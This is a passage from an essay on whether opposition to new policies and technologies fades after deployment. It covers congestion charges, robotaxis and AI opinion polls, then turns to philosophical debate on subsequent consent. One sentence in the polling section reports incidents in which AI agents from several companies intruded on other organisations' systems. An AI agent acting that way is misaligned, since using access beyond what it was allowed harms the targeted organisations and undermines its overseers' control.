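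Americans said using a phone while driving was less important to them if they had read that a ban would definitely apply to them than if they had read about a definite ban in India. They said it was more important if they had read that officials might still vote down the American ban, even when the chance of that was "quite small". The certainty of the Indian ban made no significant difference.

These results are striking, but the groups were small, with about 25 people in each condition of the first experiment and 32 in the second. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that certainty always has this effect. Their example is a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages, a policy that people would probably not rationalise however certain it was.

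If the results are right, early opposition to a technology is not a neutral baseline either, because some of it may come from people's belief that they can still stop the technology. Hearing that AI is inevitable gives people a reason to make peace with it. People who hear that a legislature may ban it lack that reason, even if they know the same facts about AI.

### From personal losses to public benefits

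*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) compares resistance to policies before and after they take effect, using survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments on another 4,629. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* summarizes the studies one by one for animal advocates.

The survey data came from 26 European countries in 2005 and 2006. Between the two surveys, Belgium, Scotland and Spain went from planning a ban on smoking in indoor workplaces to enforcing one. The average rating of opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and by 6% in Belgium, but did not fall significantly in Spain. Granulo and colleagues suggest that the argument continued in Spain because its ban was only partial. That would fit the idea that people resist what still seems open to change, but with only three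 countries this is a guess. The data also can't show whether opposition fell in Scotland and Belgium because people adjusted to the bans or because they learned what smoke-free workplaces were like.

The experiments rule out that possibility because the policies were imaginary. Participants in the United Kingdom and Germany read either that the government would introduce a measure in a year or that the same measure had already been in force for a year. They then rated their anger at the government.

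- 719 people in the UK read about new taxes on cars, alcohol or meat. Anger was lower for all three when the tax was already in place, though the difference was smaller for meat.
- 244 people in the UK read about compulsory vaccination, and 809 people in Germany about a speed limit on motorways. Anger was again lower for the existing measure, whether or not people generally supported vaccination or speed limits.
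- 2,857 people in the UK, across three experiments, read about a ban on driving to work. These experiments also looked at what people were thinking about when they judged the ban.

Overall, resistance was 16% lower when people read about an existing policy. Nobody had lived under these policies, so experience cannot explain the difference. But people may still have drawn a sensible inference. A vaccination mandate that has lasted a year has presumably not led to disaster or brought down the government, and people reading about a mandate planned for next year don't have that evidence.

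Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in attention. In the driving experiments, people thought more about what they would personally lose when the ban was still to come than when it was already in place. Asking people to write about their losses increased resistance, and telling them about the intended benefits to society reduced it. Böhm says in Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) that personal losses "recede into the background" once a rule is in force, and people become more aware of what society gains.

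This explanation does not fit neatly under either learning or adjusting. A driver who once thought mainly about her commute and now thinks mainly about clean air has not discovered a new fact, but she has not necessarily deceived herself either. The experiments show that her attention shifts, but not whether she was ignoring the clean air before or is ignoring a real loss now. They also measured anger, frustration and a sense of lost freedom, and a person can stop being angry about a policy without approving of it.

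### The Gothenburg test

Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. It provides the most direct test of the two explanations, because researchers asked people there about their beliefs as well as their support. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, sent out postal surveys before and after the charge began. Attitudes became more positive, as they had in other cities, and the researchers estimated how much of the change came from each of several sources:

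- the benefits and costs turning out differently from what people expected
- the use of the revenue, which the authorities had set aside for particular purposes
- people coming to think of the charge as a different kind of issue
- changes in related attitudes, for example to the environment, fairness, taxation, or charging for things in general

Some of these factors contributed to the change, but the main cause was status quo bias. None of the change came from the benefits being larger than people had expected. This undermines the usual story, in which drivers oppose a charge, see the traffic clear and admit they were wrong.

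The result does not rule out learning. The researchers report that larger benefits contributed nothing, but people could still have learned that the costs were smaller than they had feared. Status quo bias is also hard to measure directly, so researchers have to infer it from changes in support that changes in people's beliefs don't explain. They could therefore mistake a cause that the survey missed for status quo bias.

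Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, an article from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Börjesson describes a "feedback loop" in which people who like a charge are more inclined to believe it works, and people who believe it works are more inclined to like it. If supporters say the charge cleared the traffic, that belief may be a result of their support rather than the reason for it.

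Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing two cities in Sweden with one in Finland and one in France. Much the same underlying attitudes explained how people in all four cities would vote on a charge. They infer that support rises after introduction mainly because people tend to favour the current situation, rather than because their attitudes or sense of self-interest have changed. This supports the earlier study but is not fully independent of it, since Börjesson worked on both.

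Status quo bias may have raised general support for Gothenburg's congestion charge, but self-interest still affected attitudes. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion*, a study of the city's car owners, found that paying the charge made people less favourable to it, even after allowing for their beliefs about its effects. Whether they expected the charge to do good and thought it fair mattered more than paying.

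The rise in support was also too small to win a vote. After a year opinion was still evenly divided, according to Börjesson. In an advisory referendum in September 2014, about 57% of the city's voters opposed keeping the charge, but politicians kept it anyway. This result is compatible with the survey, because support can rise a good deal and still fall short of a majority. If the survey's explanation is right, the charge would probably have lost by more in a vote held before it began.

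The comparison with Stockholm counts against the view that being the status quo is decisive. Stockholm's voters backed their charge when it had been switched off for seven weeks, while Gothenburg's voters rejected theirs when it was running. Gothenburg kept its charge after the vote, so anyone who looks only at which charges are still running will count it as a success alongside Stockholm's.

### From tolls to technologies

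Most of this research is about bans, taxes and charges, which differ from a technology such as a chatbot in ways that could matter. A toll takes something away from nearly everyone who drives, and it starts on a known date. A chatbot gives its users something new and spreads gradually, so there may be no single day on which it becomes the status quo. Reactance is a response to losing a freedom, and rationalisation is a response to being stuck with something, so a person who can ignore a chatbot has less reason for either. Both seem more relevant to AI that people can't avoid, such as software that sorts job applications.

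Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, ran four studies of attitudes to technology, with 2,454 American adults in total. In the first, they described aerogel, an extremely light material that few people have heard of. They told some participants that it dated from 15 years before they were born, and others that it dated from 15 years after. People judged its effect on society more favourably when they thought it was older than they were. In the other three studies, people's age when a real technology appeared strongly predicted what they thought of it.

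The aerogel result is uncertain. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found no significant difference. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.15 when aerogel was older than the participant and 1.04 when it was younger. The standardized difference was 0.25 in the original study and 0.10 in Wu's (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). The plausible range around Wu's estimate, −0.10 to 0.30, includes both zero and the original result, so the effect could be small or nonexistent.

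The evidence of a pattern is firmer for the real technologies, but the cause is less clear because researchers can't assign people a year of birth. Older people may dislike a recent invention because it disrupted a world they knew, or because its makers designed it for someone else. Even if people do prefer the technologies they grew up with, this difference between generations does not show that an adult who opposed a technology will come to accept it within a few years.

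Status quo bias may also be short-lived when people get to choose again. *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?* describes an experiment in which people made the same kind of health insurance decision several times. The starting option influenced their first choice, but in later rounds the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. People can decide each day whether to use a chatbot, so this bias might wear off for personal use, but the public seldom gets a second chance to decide whether a company should have deployed one.

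AI systems also keep changing after people have got used to them, much more often than road tolls do. When Stockholm's authorities revised their congestion charge in 2016, support fell, according to the presentation *Swedish congestion charges long term effects*. Support for the old charge did not fully carry over to the new one. If AI is similar, people who have got used to a chatbot that answers questions may still object when its maker turns it into an agent that acts on its own.

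## Has AI become more accepted as it has spread?

Americans use AI far more than they did three years ago and worry about it just as much. Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the answers below, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures on ChatGPT.

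| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Use of any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. In 2026, Pew changed the wording of its questions about use, which may account for part of the rise, but ChatGPT use had nearly doubled before the change.

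Concern jumped by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming famous, and has been roughly flat since. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so the jump probably came more from what people had heard about AI than from trying it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a similar change in Switzerland, based on two representative surveys of about 1,500 people each, from early 2022 and summer 2023. Acceptance of AI fell in four of the seven decision-making situations the researchers described, and people wanted more human oversight.

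Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose 19 points within four months of its start. Pew's figures show no such recovery for AI, even after years of use. People may still have become somewhat more used to AI without the figures showing it. Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI, which is more like asking Americans about building new nuclear plants than about the ones they already have. AI has also changed, so someone who has stopped worrying about chatbots may now worry about agents and give Pew the same answer in 2026 as in 2023.

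Two age groups also moved in opposite directions while the total stayed flat. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%, as one would expect if they were getting used to AI. But adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, so if using AI reassured people, concern should have fallen first among the young.

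### Better for two years, then worse

Opinion has moved more in other American survey series than in Pew's. In the surveys that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52% see equal harm and good, and 9% see more good. Napolitan News Service has asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by one point in June 2023, by 20 points in July 2025, and by one point again that December.

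In the summer of 2025, one could reasonably have concluded from these two series that Americans were becoming more accepting of AI, but a year later that was no longer true. As with nuclear power, whether acceptance has grown depends on the end date of the data.

Americans' views of AI worsened even as more of them used it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose further, from 56% to 70%. Among people with jobs, the share concerned that AI might make their own obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

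Americans have soured on AI even as they have come to rate it more highly at some tasks. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who rated AI worse than humans fell seven points for driving, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. People can learn that a technology works better than they thought without liking it any more, particularly if it does their job.

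### Too fast, and who should decide

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too quickly or that companies should slow down or stop. In September, CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55% said slow down or stop. About a week later, Quinnipiac offered the options of stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of them, probably because few people oppose a safety evaluation.

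A more neutral version comes from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said in late September that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was too slow. The poll followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems, but these can't explain most of the result, because Gottfried and colleagues had already found in February that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly.

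These answers count against any claim that the public has endorsed the pace at which companies are deploying new AI systems. They don't show whether people accept the systems already in use, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still be glad to have the chatbot they use.

Only one of these polls included a question about who should decide. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for the news site Semafor on a September survey of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI development, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. The result is believable, but members of the public were always likely to choose themselves over billionaires. The poll was also done for Who Decides, a group that wanted this answer. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, describes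 it as a new non-profit that has raised $10 million so far. Its founder, Alex Bores, is a New York state legislator who had just lost a race for Congress in which a group funded partly by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him.

The same voters ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about, which suggests why a politician could ignore the majority without much risk. The low ranking does not mean they were content to leave AI to the companies, since people can want a say in something they seldom think about.

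### Britain and elsewhere

British opinion of AI held steady at first and then worsened. The share of adults who think AI brings more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (2026), which surveyed 3,510 people in the latest round. About as many adults agreed that AI would benefit them personally in 2026 (36%) as in 2023 (38%), but the share who disagreed nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%, while the share with no view either way fell by ten points. People who were undecided seem to have formed opinions, mostly negative ones. The ONS changed its definition of AI between surveys, for instance by adding self-driving vehicles, so small differences mean little, but the change is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise since 2024 in the share who see more risks than benefits.

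YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes the same trend in September 2026. As in America, many people use AI despite the worry, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week. In an earlier poll of 1,287 British adults, from December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and YouGov concluded that exposure to AI "has not built trust". A single poll can't establish that, because trust might have been even lower without the exposure.

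Use is rising well beyond these two countries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US who had ever used a system such as ChatGPT rose from 40% to 61% in a year. International surveys usually find people in China and much of South-East Asia more favourable to AI than Americans or Britons are. But where most people liked a technology from the start, as with IVF in Australia, later support doesn't show whether opponents change their minds.

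### Do people who use AI come to like it?

People who use AI think better of it than people who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults from June and July. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Heavy users were as likely to expect a positive impact as a negative one, and most of the rest were in between.

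People who like AI are more likely to take it up, and people who dislike it can stop, so users could have a better opinion of AI than non-users even if using it changed no one's mind. In the previous round of Annenberg's survey, in February and March, non-users were only 12 points more likely than heavy users to expect a negative impact. By the summer the gap was 25 points, although opinion in the sample as a whole had barely moved. Over the same months the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. These figures would fit if some critics had given up AI and joined the non-users, but the summer survey had only 253 non-users, so some of the difference could also be chance.

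British evidence supports this. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of people said they deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because they worry about privacy and security. When people like these cut back, the remaining users look more satisfied, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Annenberg's panel avoids this problem because the same 1,241 people answered both rounds. The share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. The panel could detect a real change, since opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose by 12.5 points. However, the rounds were only four months apart, and most respondents had encountered AI long before the first. Studies that survey people closer to their first use are more informative, but their findings conflict.

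- *Patients and health care.* *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* describes a study that asked people twice about the benefits and risks of AI in health care. Of those who began with "don't know", almost three in ten of the people exposed to ChatGPT had moved to "benefits" by the second survey, about twice the proportion among the unexposed. In the population overall, enthusiasm cooled.
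- *Government employees.* *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed 124 employees of an American state transport department through a trial of generative AI tools. They rated the tools as less useful after using them than they had expected beforehand. They went on using them for messages and summaries but less for charts and presentations.
- *Painters.* *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters, whose average rating of AI in creative work rose from 1.20 in 2022 to 5.07 in 2023 and 8.07 in 2024.

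The painters' views changed as dramatically as any in Stockholm. They worried less about competition and the loss of creativity as they grew more familiar with the tools. But the tools also improved enormously over those two years, and AI was becoming normal in the painters' trade, so they had reason to accept it whatever they thought of the pictures. The study did not compare them with painters who had no exposure to AI.

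An experiment can separate the effect of using AI from people's reasons for using it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with a chatbot or a person. They then exchanged messages with one or the other for five minutes. The AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it, but talking to the AI shifted later preferences even among people who had not chosen it. The study covered one conversation and measured preferences straight afterwards, so the effect may fade. Still, it is direct evidence that contact with AI can change people's preferences even when they did not choose the contact and got no better support from it.

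Using AI changes some people's opinions of it, sometimes for the worse. Nothing in these studies suggests that using it improves opinions enough to outweigh whatever has been making national opinion less favorable.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Robotaxis, which are taxis with no driver, are the best example of an AI system that people opposed and later came to approve of. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, partly because the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were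 unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo continued to operate.

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports polls of San Francisco voters on whether to allow driverless vehicles to operate on the city's roads and carry passengers. In September 2023, 44% were in favour and 51% against. By July 2025, 67% were in favour and 29% against, and strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%.

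GrowSF, a local political group that campaigns for the technology, celebrates the poll and says the most vocal critics "have been won over by real-world performance". The two polls surveyed different voters, so they can't show this. The starting point also makes the rise look larger, because September 2023 was a month after a bitter public fight over the state's decision. Stockholm's lowest reading similarly came just before its trial. The cars were already on the streets by September 2023, so that poll doesn't measure opinion before deployment.

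An independent poll still supports the result. In 2026 the *San Francisco Chronicle* surveyed 1,077 registered voters, and the trade magazine Mass Transit carried its report. The poll found that 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF's favourable share was much higher, at 67%, but its question had no option for mixed feelings. Among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both polls.

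By the time the *Chronicle* published its poll, Waymo had given people new reasons to object. During power cuts in December, hundreds of its cars had stopped at junctions because they could not navigate them without working traffic lights. Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. Approval that survives such incidents probably reflects more than novelty. Among self-described progressives, however, opponents outnumbered supporters by 30% to 25%.

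Judging by the reasons they gave, the people GrowSF surveyed fit the learning explanation better than Gothenburg's drivers did. When supporters were asked why they backed the cars, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 18% said the service was dependable or efficient, and 16% said it was safer than ride-hailing with a driver. Another 12% said it was "the way of the future", which sounds more like accepting the inevitable. As with congestion charges, though, supporters may believe the cars are safe because they like them. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, has long questioned the companies' reports that robotaxis make streets safer.

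The San Francisco case also has a selection problem, because residents in 2025 were judging the company that had kept its permit. If Cruise's cars had stayed on the road and hurt more people, support might not have risen. The suspension may therefore have raised public approval as much as familiarity did. If so, San Francisco is a poor precedent for deploying a technology that no regulator can withdraw.

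### Why robotaxis and not AI in general?

Part of the difference is in what pollsters ask about. A robotaxi is one product doing one job, while "AI" covers everything from chatbots to weapons. People are often more positive about particular uses. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of American adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say they hurt it, while 40% expect AI's effect on society to be negative and 16% positive. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% bad. In its summer survey, 12% expected a positive effect on jobs and 58% a negative one. Chatbots are a closer comparison for robotaxis than AI as a whole, and the contrast with San Francisco is much smaller when the two are compared.

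Robotaxis are also easier to judge. People who never ride in one can see whether it stops at crossings, and the city hears about it when one hits somebody. But nobody can watch an algorithm sort job applications, or see yet how AI will affect employment over the next ten years. Job losses from robotaxis fall mainly on drivers, whose unions have lobbied for tighter limits on the companies, while office workers have more to fear from chatbots.

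*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. It found that people who had used ride-hailing apps, and so had already trusted someone else to drive, were more favourable to autonomous vehicles. People who knew more about AI were also more favourable to its use in cars, surgery and cyber defence, though not in weapons. These are correlations, and the surveys predate ChatGPT. But they suggest that San Francisco, with its many ride-hailing customers and technology workers, was an unusually easy place for robotaxis to gain acceptance.

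Being visible and local is not enough to win approval. Data centres are both, yet in Annenberg's surveys opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Unlike robotaxis, which neighbours can ride, data centres serve customers who may live anywhere. Using AI heavily doesn't seem to reduce opposition much either, since 60% of heavy users opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 64% of non-users.

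## Can approval given afterwards justify a decision made without it?

By 2025 most San Francisco voters favoured robotaxis, which a majority had opposed two years earlier. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a change of mind can justify an act done without permission, though their examples are mostly about parents, surgeons and rescuers. Subsequent consent would be a useful justification if it worked, because a rescuer could defend dragging a stranger off an unsafe bridge without claiming to know better than the stranger what is good for him.

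Gerald Dworkin suggested the idea in a 1972 article on paternalism, the practice of interfering with people for their own good. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) quotes the passage in which Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. He called this later agreement "future-oriented consent" and offered it as a limit on parents' power, under which they may impose only what they can expect the child to come to welcome.

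Rosemary Carter developed the remark into a theory in 1977. On her view, people have a right not to be interfered with, which they can give up by consenting either beforehand or afterwards. Van De Veer quotes her condition in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979). Later consent counts if the person either gives it explicitly or is merely disposed to give it when asked or on learning some relevant fact. So someone who never says anything about what happened to her may still have consented to it.

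### Can a later yes cancel an earlier right?

Van De Veer's main objection is that approval given afterwards comes too late to remove a right. A person who can give up a right keeps it until she gives it up. Suppose your neighbour takes your bicycle on Monday without asking, and on Friday you tell him it was fine. You still had your right to the bicycle on Monday. To remove that right, your approval on Friday would apparently have to work backwards in time, which Van De Veer dismissed as a "philosophical fiction".

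His later work added two more problems, which Chwang discusses. In the first, a gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that then explodes and kills everyone on board. You are grateful afterwards, but they still had no right to hit you. The second problem is that getting consent later depends partly on luck. The person whose consent you are counting on may be struck by lightning before she can give it, and it would be odd if that made your act wrong.

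Chwang argues that each objection to later consent applies equally to consent given in advance, which everyone accepts. One such objection concerns luck. Someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation. If we judge acts by the actual facts, both the surgeon and a person relying on later consent can act wrongly through bad luck. If we judge them by what the actor reasonably believed, neither has acted wrongly. It is a mistake to judge earlier consent by one standard and later consent by the other.

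This answers the lightning objection. But if reasonable expectation is the standard, the consent that eventually arrives does not justify the decision, as Chwang accepts. The justification depends on what the actor had good reason to expect at the time. Before Stockholm's trial, the precedents from Norway's toll rings were mixed, so they gave little support for going ahead in the expectation of later approval, even though the approval came.

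### Consent as not minding

Chwang answers the plane case by separating consent from gratitude. You can consent to something you don't want, such as eating at your friend's favourite restaurant when you would prefer your own. You can also be glad of something without consenting to it. Suppose a poisonous scorpion crawls into your bag just before a prankster throws the bag into a river. You may be delighted and still want to be paid for your ruined belongings.

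Chwang argues that consent involves not minding, in the practical sense of giving up the right to press charges or demand compensation. The traveller in the plane case is glad but does mind, so she has not consented, and her case is not a counterexample. Chwang gives an example from his own life, in which a graduate student cited a draft of his paper and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish to see the draft cited, but he didn't mind, and said so.

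Chwang's defence of subsequent consent is the best known, but it gives little support to arguments from opinion polls. Polls measure approval, which Chwang distinguishes from consent. A voter who calls robotaxis a good thing may still want compensation if one hits her. Chwang adds in a note that having no attitude is not the same as not minding, so people who have never thought about a technology have not consented to it either.

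Another problem with the account is that consenting afterwards gives up a claim you already have against the other person, whereas consenting beforehand prevents that claim from arising. Cancelling a debt, for example, does not mean that nobody borrowed the money. Chwang partly recognises this when he suggests "forgiveness" as a possible name for subsequent consent, but people usually forgive what they think was wrong. Later consent can therefore settle what should happen next, such as whether anyone should sue or apologise, without settling whether the act was permissible when it happened.

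### Changing the mind that consents

If later consent can justify an act, an unscrupulous person has a reason to manufacture that consent. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who does things to bystanders and then brainwashes them into consenting. More realistically, parents in a cult may raise children to endorse the restrictions the cult imposed on them, and ordinary parents also instil the values by which their children will later judge them.

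Chwang treats brainwashing as a case of someone changing her mind, which raises the question of which of her opinions should count. The same question arises when consent is given beforehand, and the latest opinion is not always the best one. For example, a sober "no" yesterday may outweigh a drunken "yes" today. Similarly, he says, an opinion from before the brainwashing surely counts for more than one from after it.

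The cult's children never had an earlier opinion, so Chwang's answer for them depends on how their consent came about. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's rational faculties. Holding a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge doesn't bypass them, since he remains free to make up his own mind. A scientist who brainwashed people into consenting *in advance* would act just as badly, so Chwang concludes that mind control is not a special problem for later consent.

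The first step assumes what it needs to prove. We discount the later opinion because we already know that brainwashing produced it. A rule to prefer the untampered opinion does not help when people disagree about what caused the change of mind.

The second step is better, but it settles only the extreme cases. Nobody tampered with the minds of the Americans who warmed to Donald Trump's presidency within days of his inauguration, but they don't seem to have reasoned their way to the new view either. Chwang admits that he leaves the line between good and bad causes of such changes vague.

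Earlier and later consent are also less symmetrical in practice than in principle. Before an act, anyone who wants to manipulate your answer has to do something extra, whereas afterwards the act itself may have changed your answer. Chwang would reply that if distortion is more common afterwards, that is a reason to use later consent carefully, not to reject it. He could add that earlier opinions can be distorted too, since people start to rationalise a law once they are sure it is coming. Both points are fair, but anyone who relies on later approval still has to show that the distortion was small.

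Chwang's bridge example suggests checking whether later consent depends on the interference having been justified. The pedestrian's consent does, since he would probably complain if he learned that the bridge had been sound all along. The scientist's victims would consent regardless. By this test, the shift in opinion in Stockholm was mixed. Votes for the congestion charge tracked the time residents saved, as they should if people were judging it on its merits, but support also rose among people who saw no effect on traffic.

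### The surgeon who guessed right

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, rejects subsequent consent, at least where the stakes are high. Sun starts with a 2013 video of a woman named Jessica on a canyon swing. Earlier that day she had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her anyway, and she was glad afterwards. Sun thinks Clayton still wronged her, because she had said no at the moment that mattered.

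Sun's reply to Chwang is about a man who needs surgery on a broken nose. His surgeon offers to do cosmetic work at the same time, and the man clearly refuses. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

Chwang could say that this patient is merely grateful, so Sun changes the case. The patient wakes up upset, though not upset enough to press charges, and after a few years he stops minding. On Chwang's account, the surgeon's act turns out to have been permissible. Sun finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree, because it would be strange if the fading of the patient's anger gave the surgeon permission to have operated.

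Chwang could reply that a refusal of surgery at the time usually outweighs consent given at some other time, since he already accepts this about sex. Sun discusses only serious intrusions on the body and allows that consent about property may follow different rules. They could probably agree about the student who cited the draft, but they disagree about cases where someone asked, was told "no" and went ahead.

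Sun also argues that withdrawing consent should be easier than giving it. Acting on someone's body without her consent is a serious wrong, while holding back after she has agreed usually isn't, so it is safer to hold back when in doubt. This argument is weaker for public policy, where holding back can also do harm. For example, if a city postpones a smoking ban until every smoker agrees, bar staff have to keep breathing smoke.

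### "I'll be glad I did it"

Even if later approval can't grant permission, it might still be evidence that the decision was good. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, examines how far such evidence goes. Her example is a choice she faced one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work, which looks like good reasoning.

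Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness would be reasonable and would not rest on any false belief. Having the baby now would still be a bad decision, because her life would go much better if she waited. If she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she had that one, so the same reasoning supports both having the baby now and waiting.

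Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Put simply, if you have good reason to think that:

- you will reasonably prefer something in the future, and
- you will not be less well informed by then, or a worse judge of what is valuable,

then you should prefer it now.

The matching principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth doesn't change, so you can treat a better-informed future self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to *want* depends partly on whom you love and who you have become, and those change. The mother can reasonably prefer the life that contains her child because she loves him, but the girl doesn't have that reason because she has no child to love yet.

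Comparing how glad you would be after each choice does not solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely balance work and family. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. But Mary would be more intensely glad of having a fifth child than of having stopped at four, because she would love the child, and being prudent does not arouse such strong feelings.

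Harman still thinks that being glad later is usually a good sign that a decision was sensible. Exceptions include gladness that is unreasonable, comes from misleading evidence, grows out of love for someone, or reflects an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. This gives some support to people who think experience is the best judge. If office workers are glad after a year that their employer bought a program, that is some evidence that buying it was sensible.

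Her argument also raises a problem for later approval that doesn't depend on bias. Someone who built a career and met their closest friends through a technology can reasonably be glad it exists, even if releasing it was a mistake. So their gladness can be well reasoned and still not show that the release was justified.

Harman's most discussed example is more contentious. She argues that parents should choose a cochlear implant for a deaf baby because deafness limits a life in important ways, even though parents who decline the implant will reasonably be glad later that they did. Many deaf people reject the premise that deafness limits a life in this way. Her case against the principle doesn't depend on that premise, since the example of the fourteen-year-old is enough.

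### The clown's broken legs

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) asks whether "you'll be glad I did it" can justify what we do to other people. Howard retells a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns, who explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, but that people now disapproved of that sort of thing.

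The father could have predicted that his son would be grateful, especially if the father himself was grateful to his own father for the same treatment, but he still should not have broken the boy's legs.

One explanation comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a psychiatrist giving a patient a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs, after which she endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. The psychiatrist says the treatment was permissible because she is glad of it, and that she is glad of it because she had it. Rawls concluded that her endorsement was irrelevant. Howard thinks this conclusion is hasty, because everyone's values have causes. A woman may be glad of her childhood piano lessons only because they taught her to love music, but that doesn't discredit her approval, since she can also say what is good about music.

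Howard also distinguishes endorsing a decision from accepting its results. Suppose a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent should never have gambled it. A survey of whether people like how things turned out doesn't measure whether they endorse the decision.

Howard's own solution is to compare the person's likely attitudes under every relevant alternative, not just the one that the decision-maker has in mind.

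| Decision | Attitude if it goes ahead | Attitude if it does not | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on a paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Sorry | Working on the paper |
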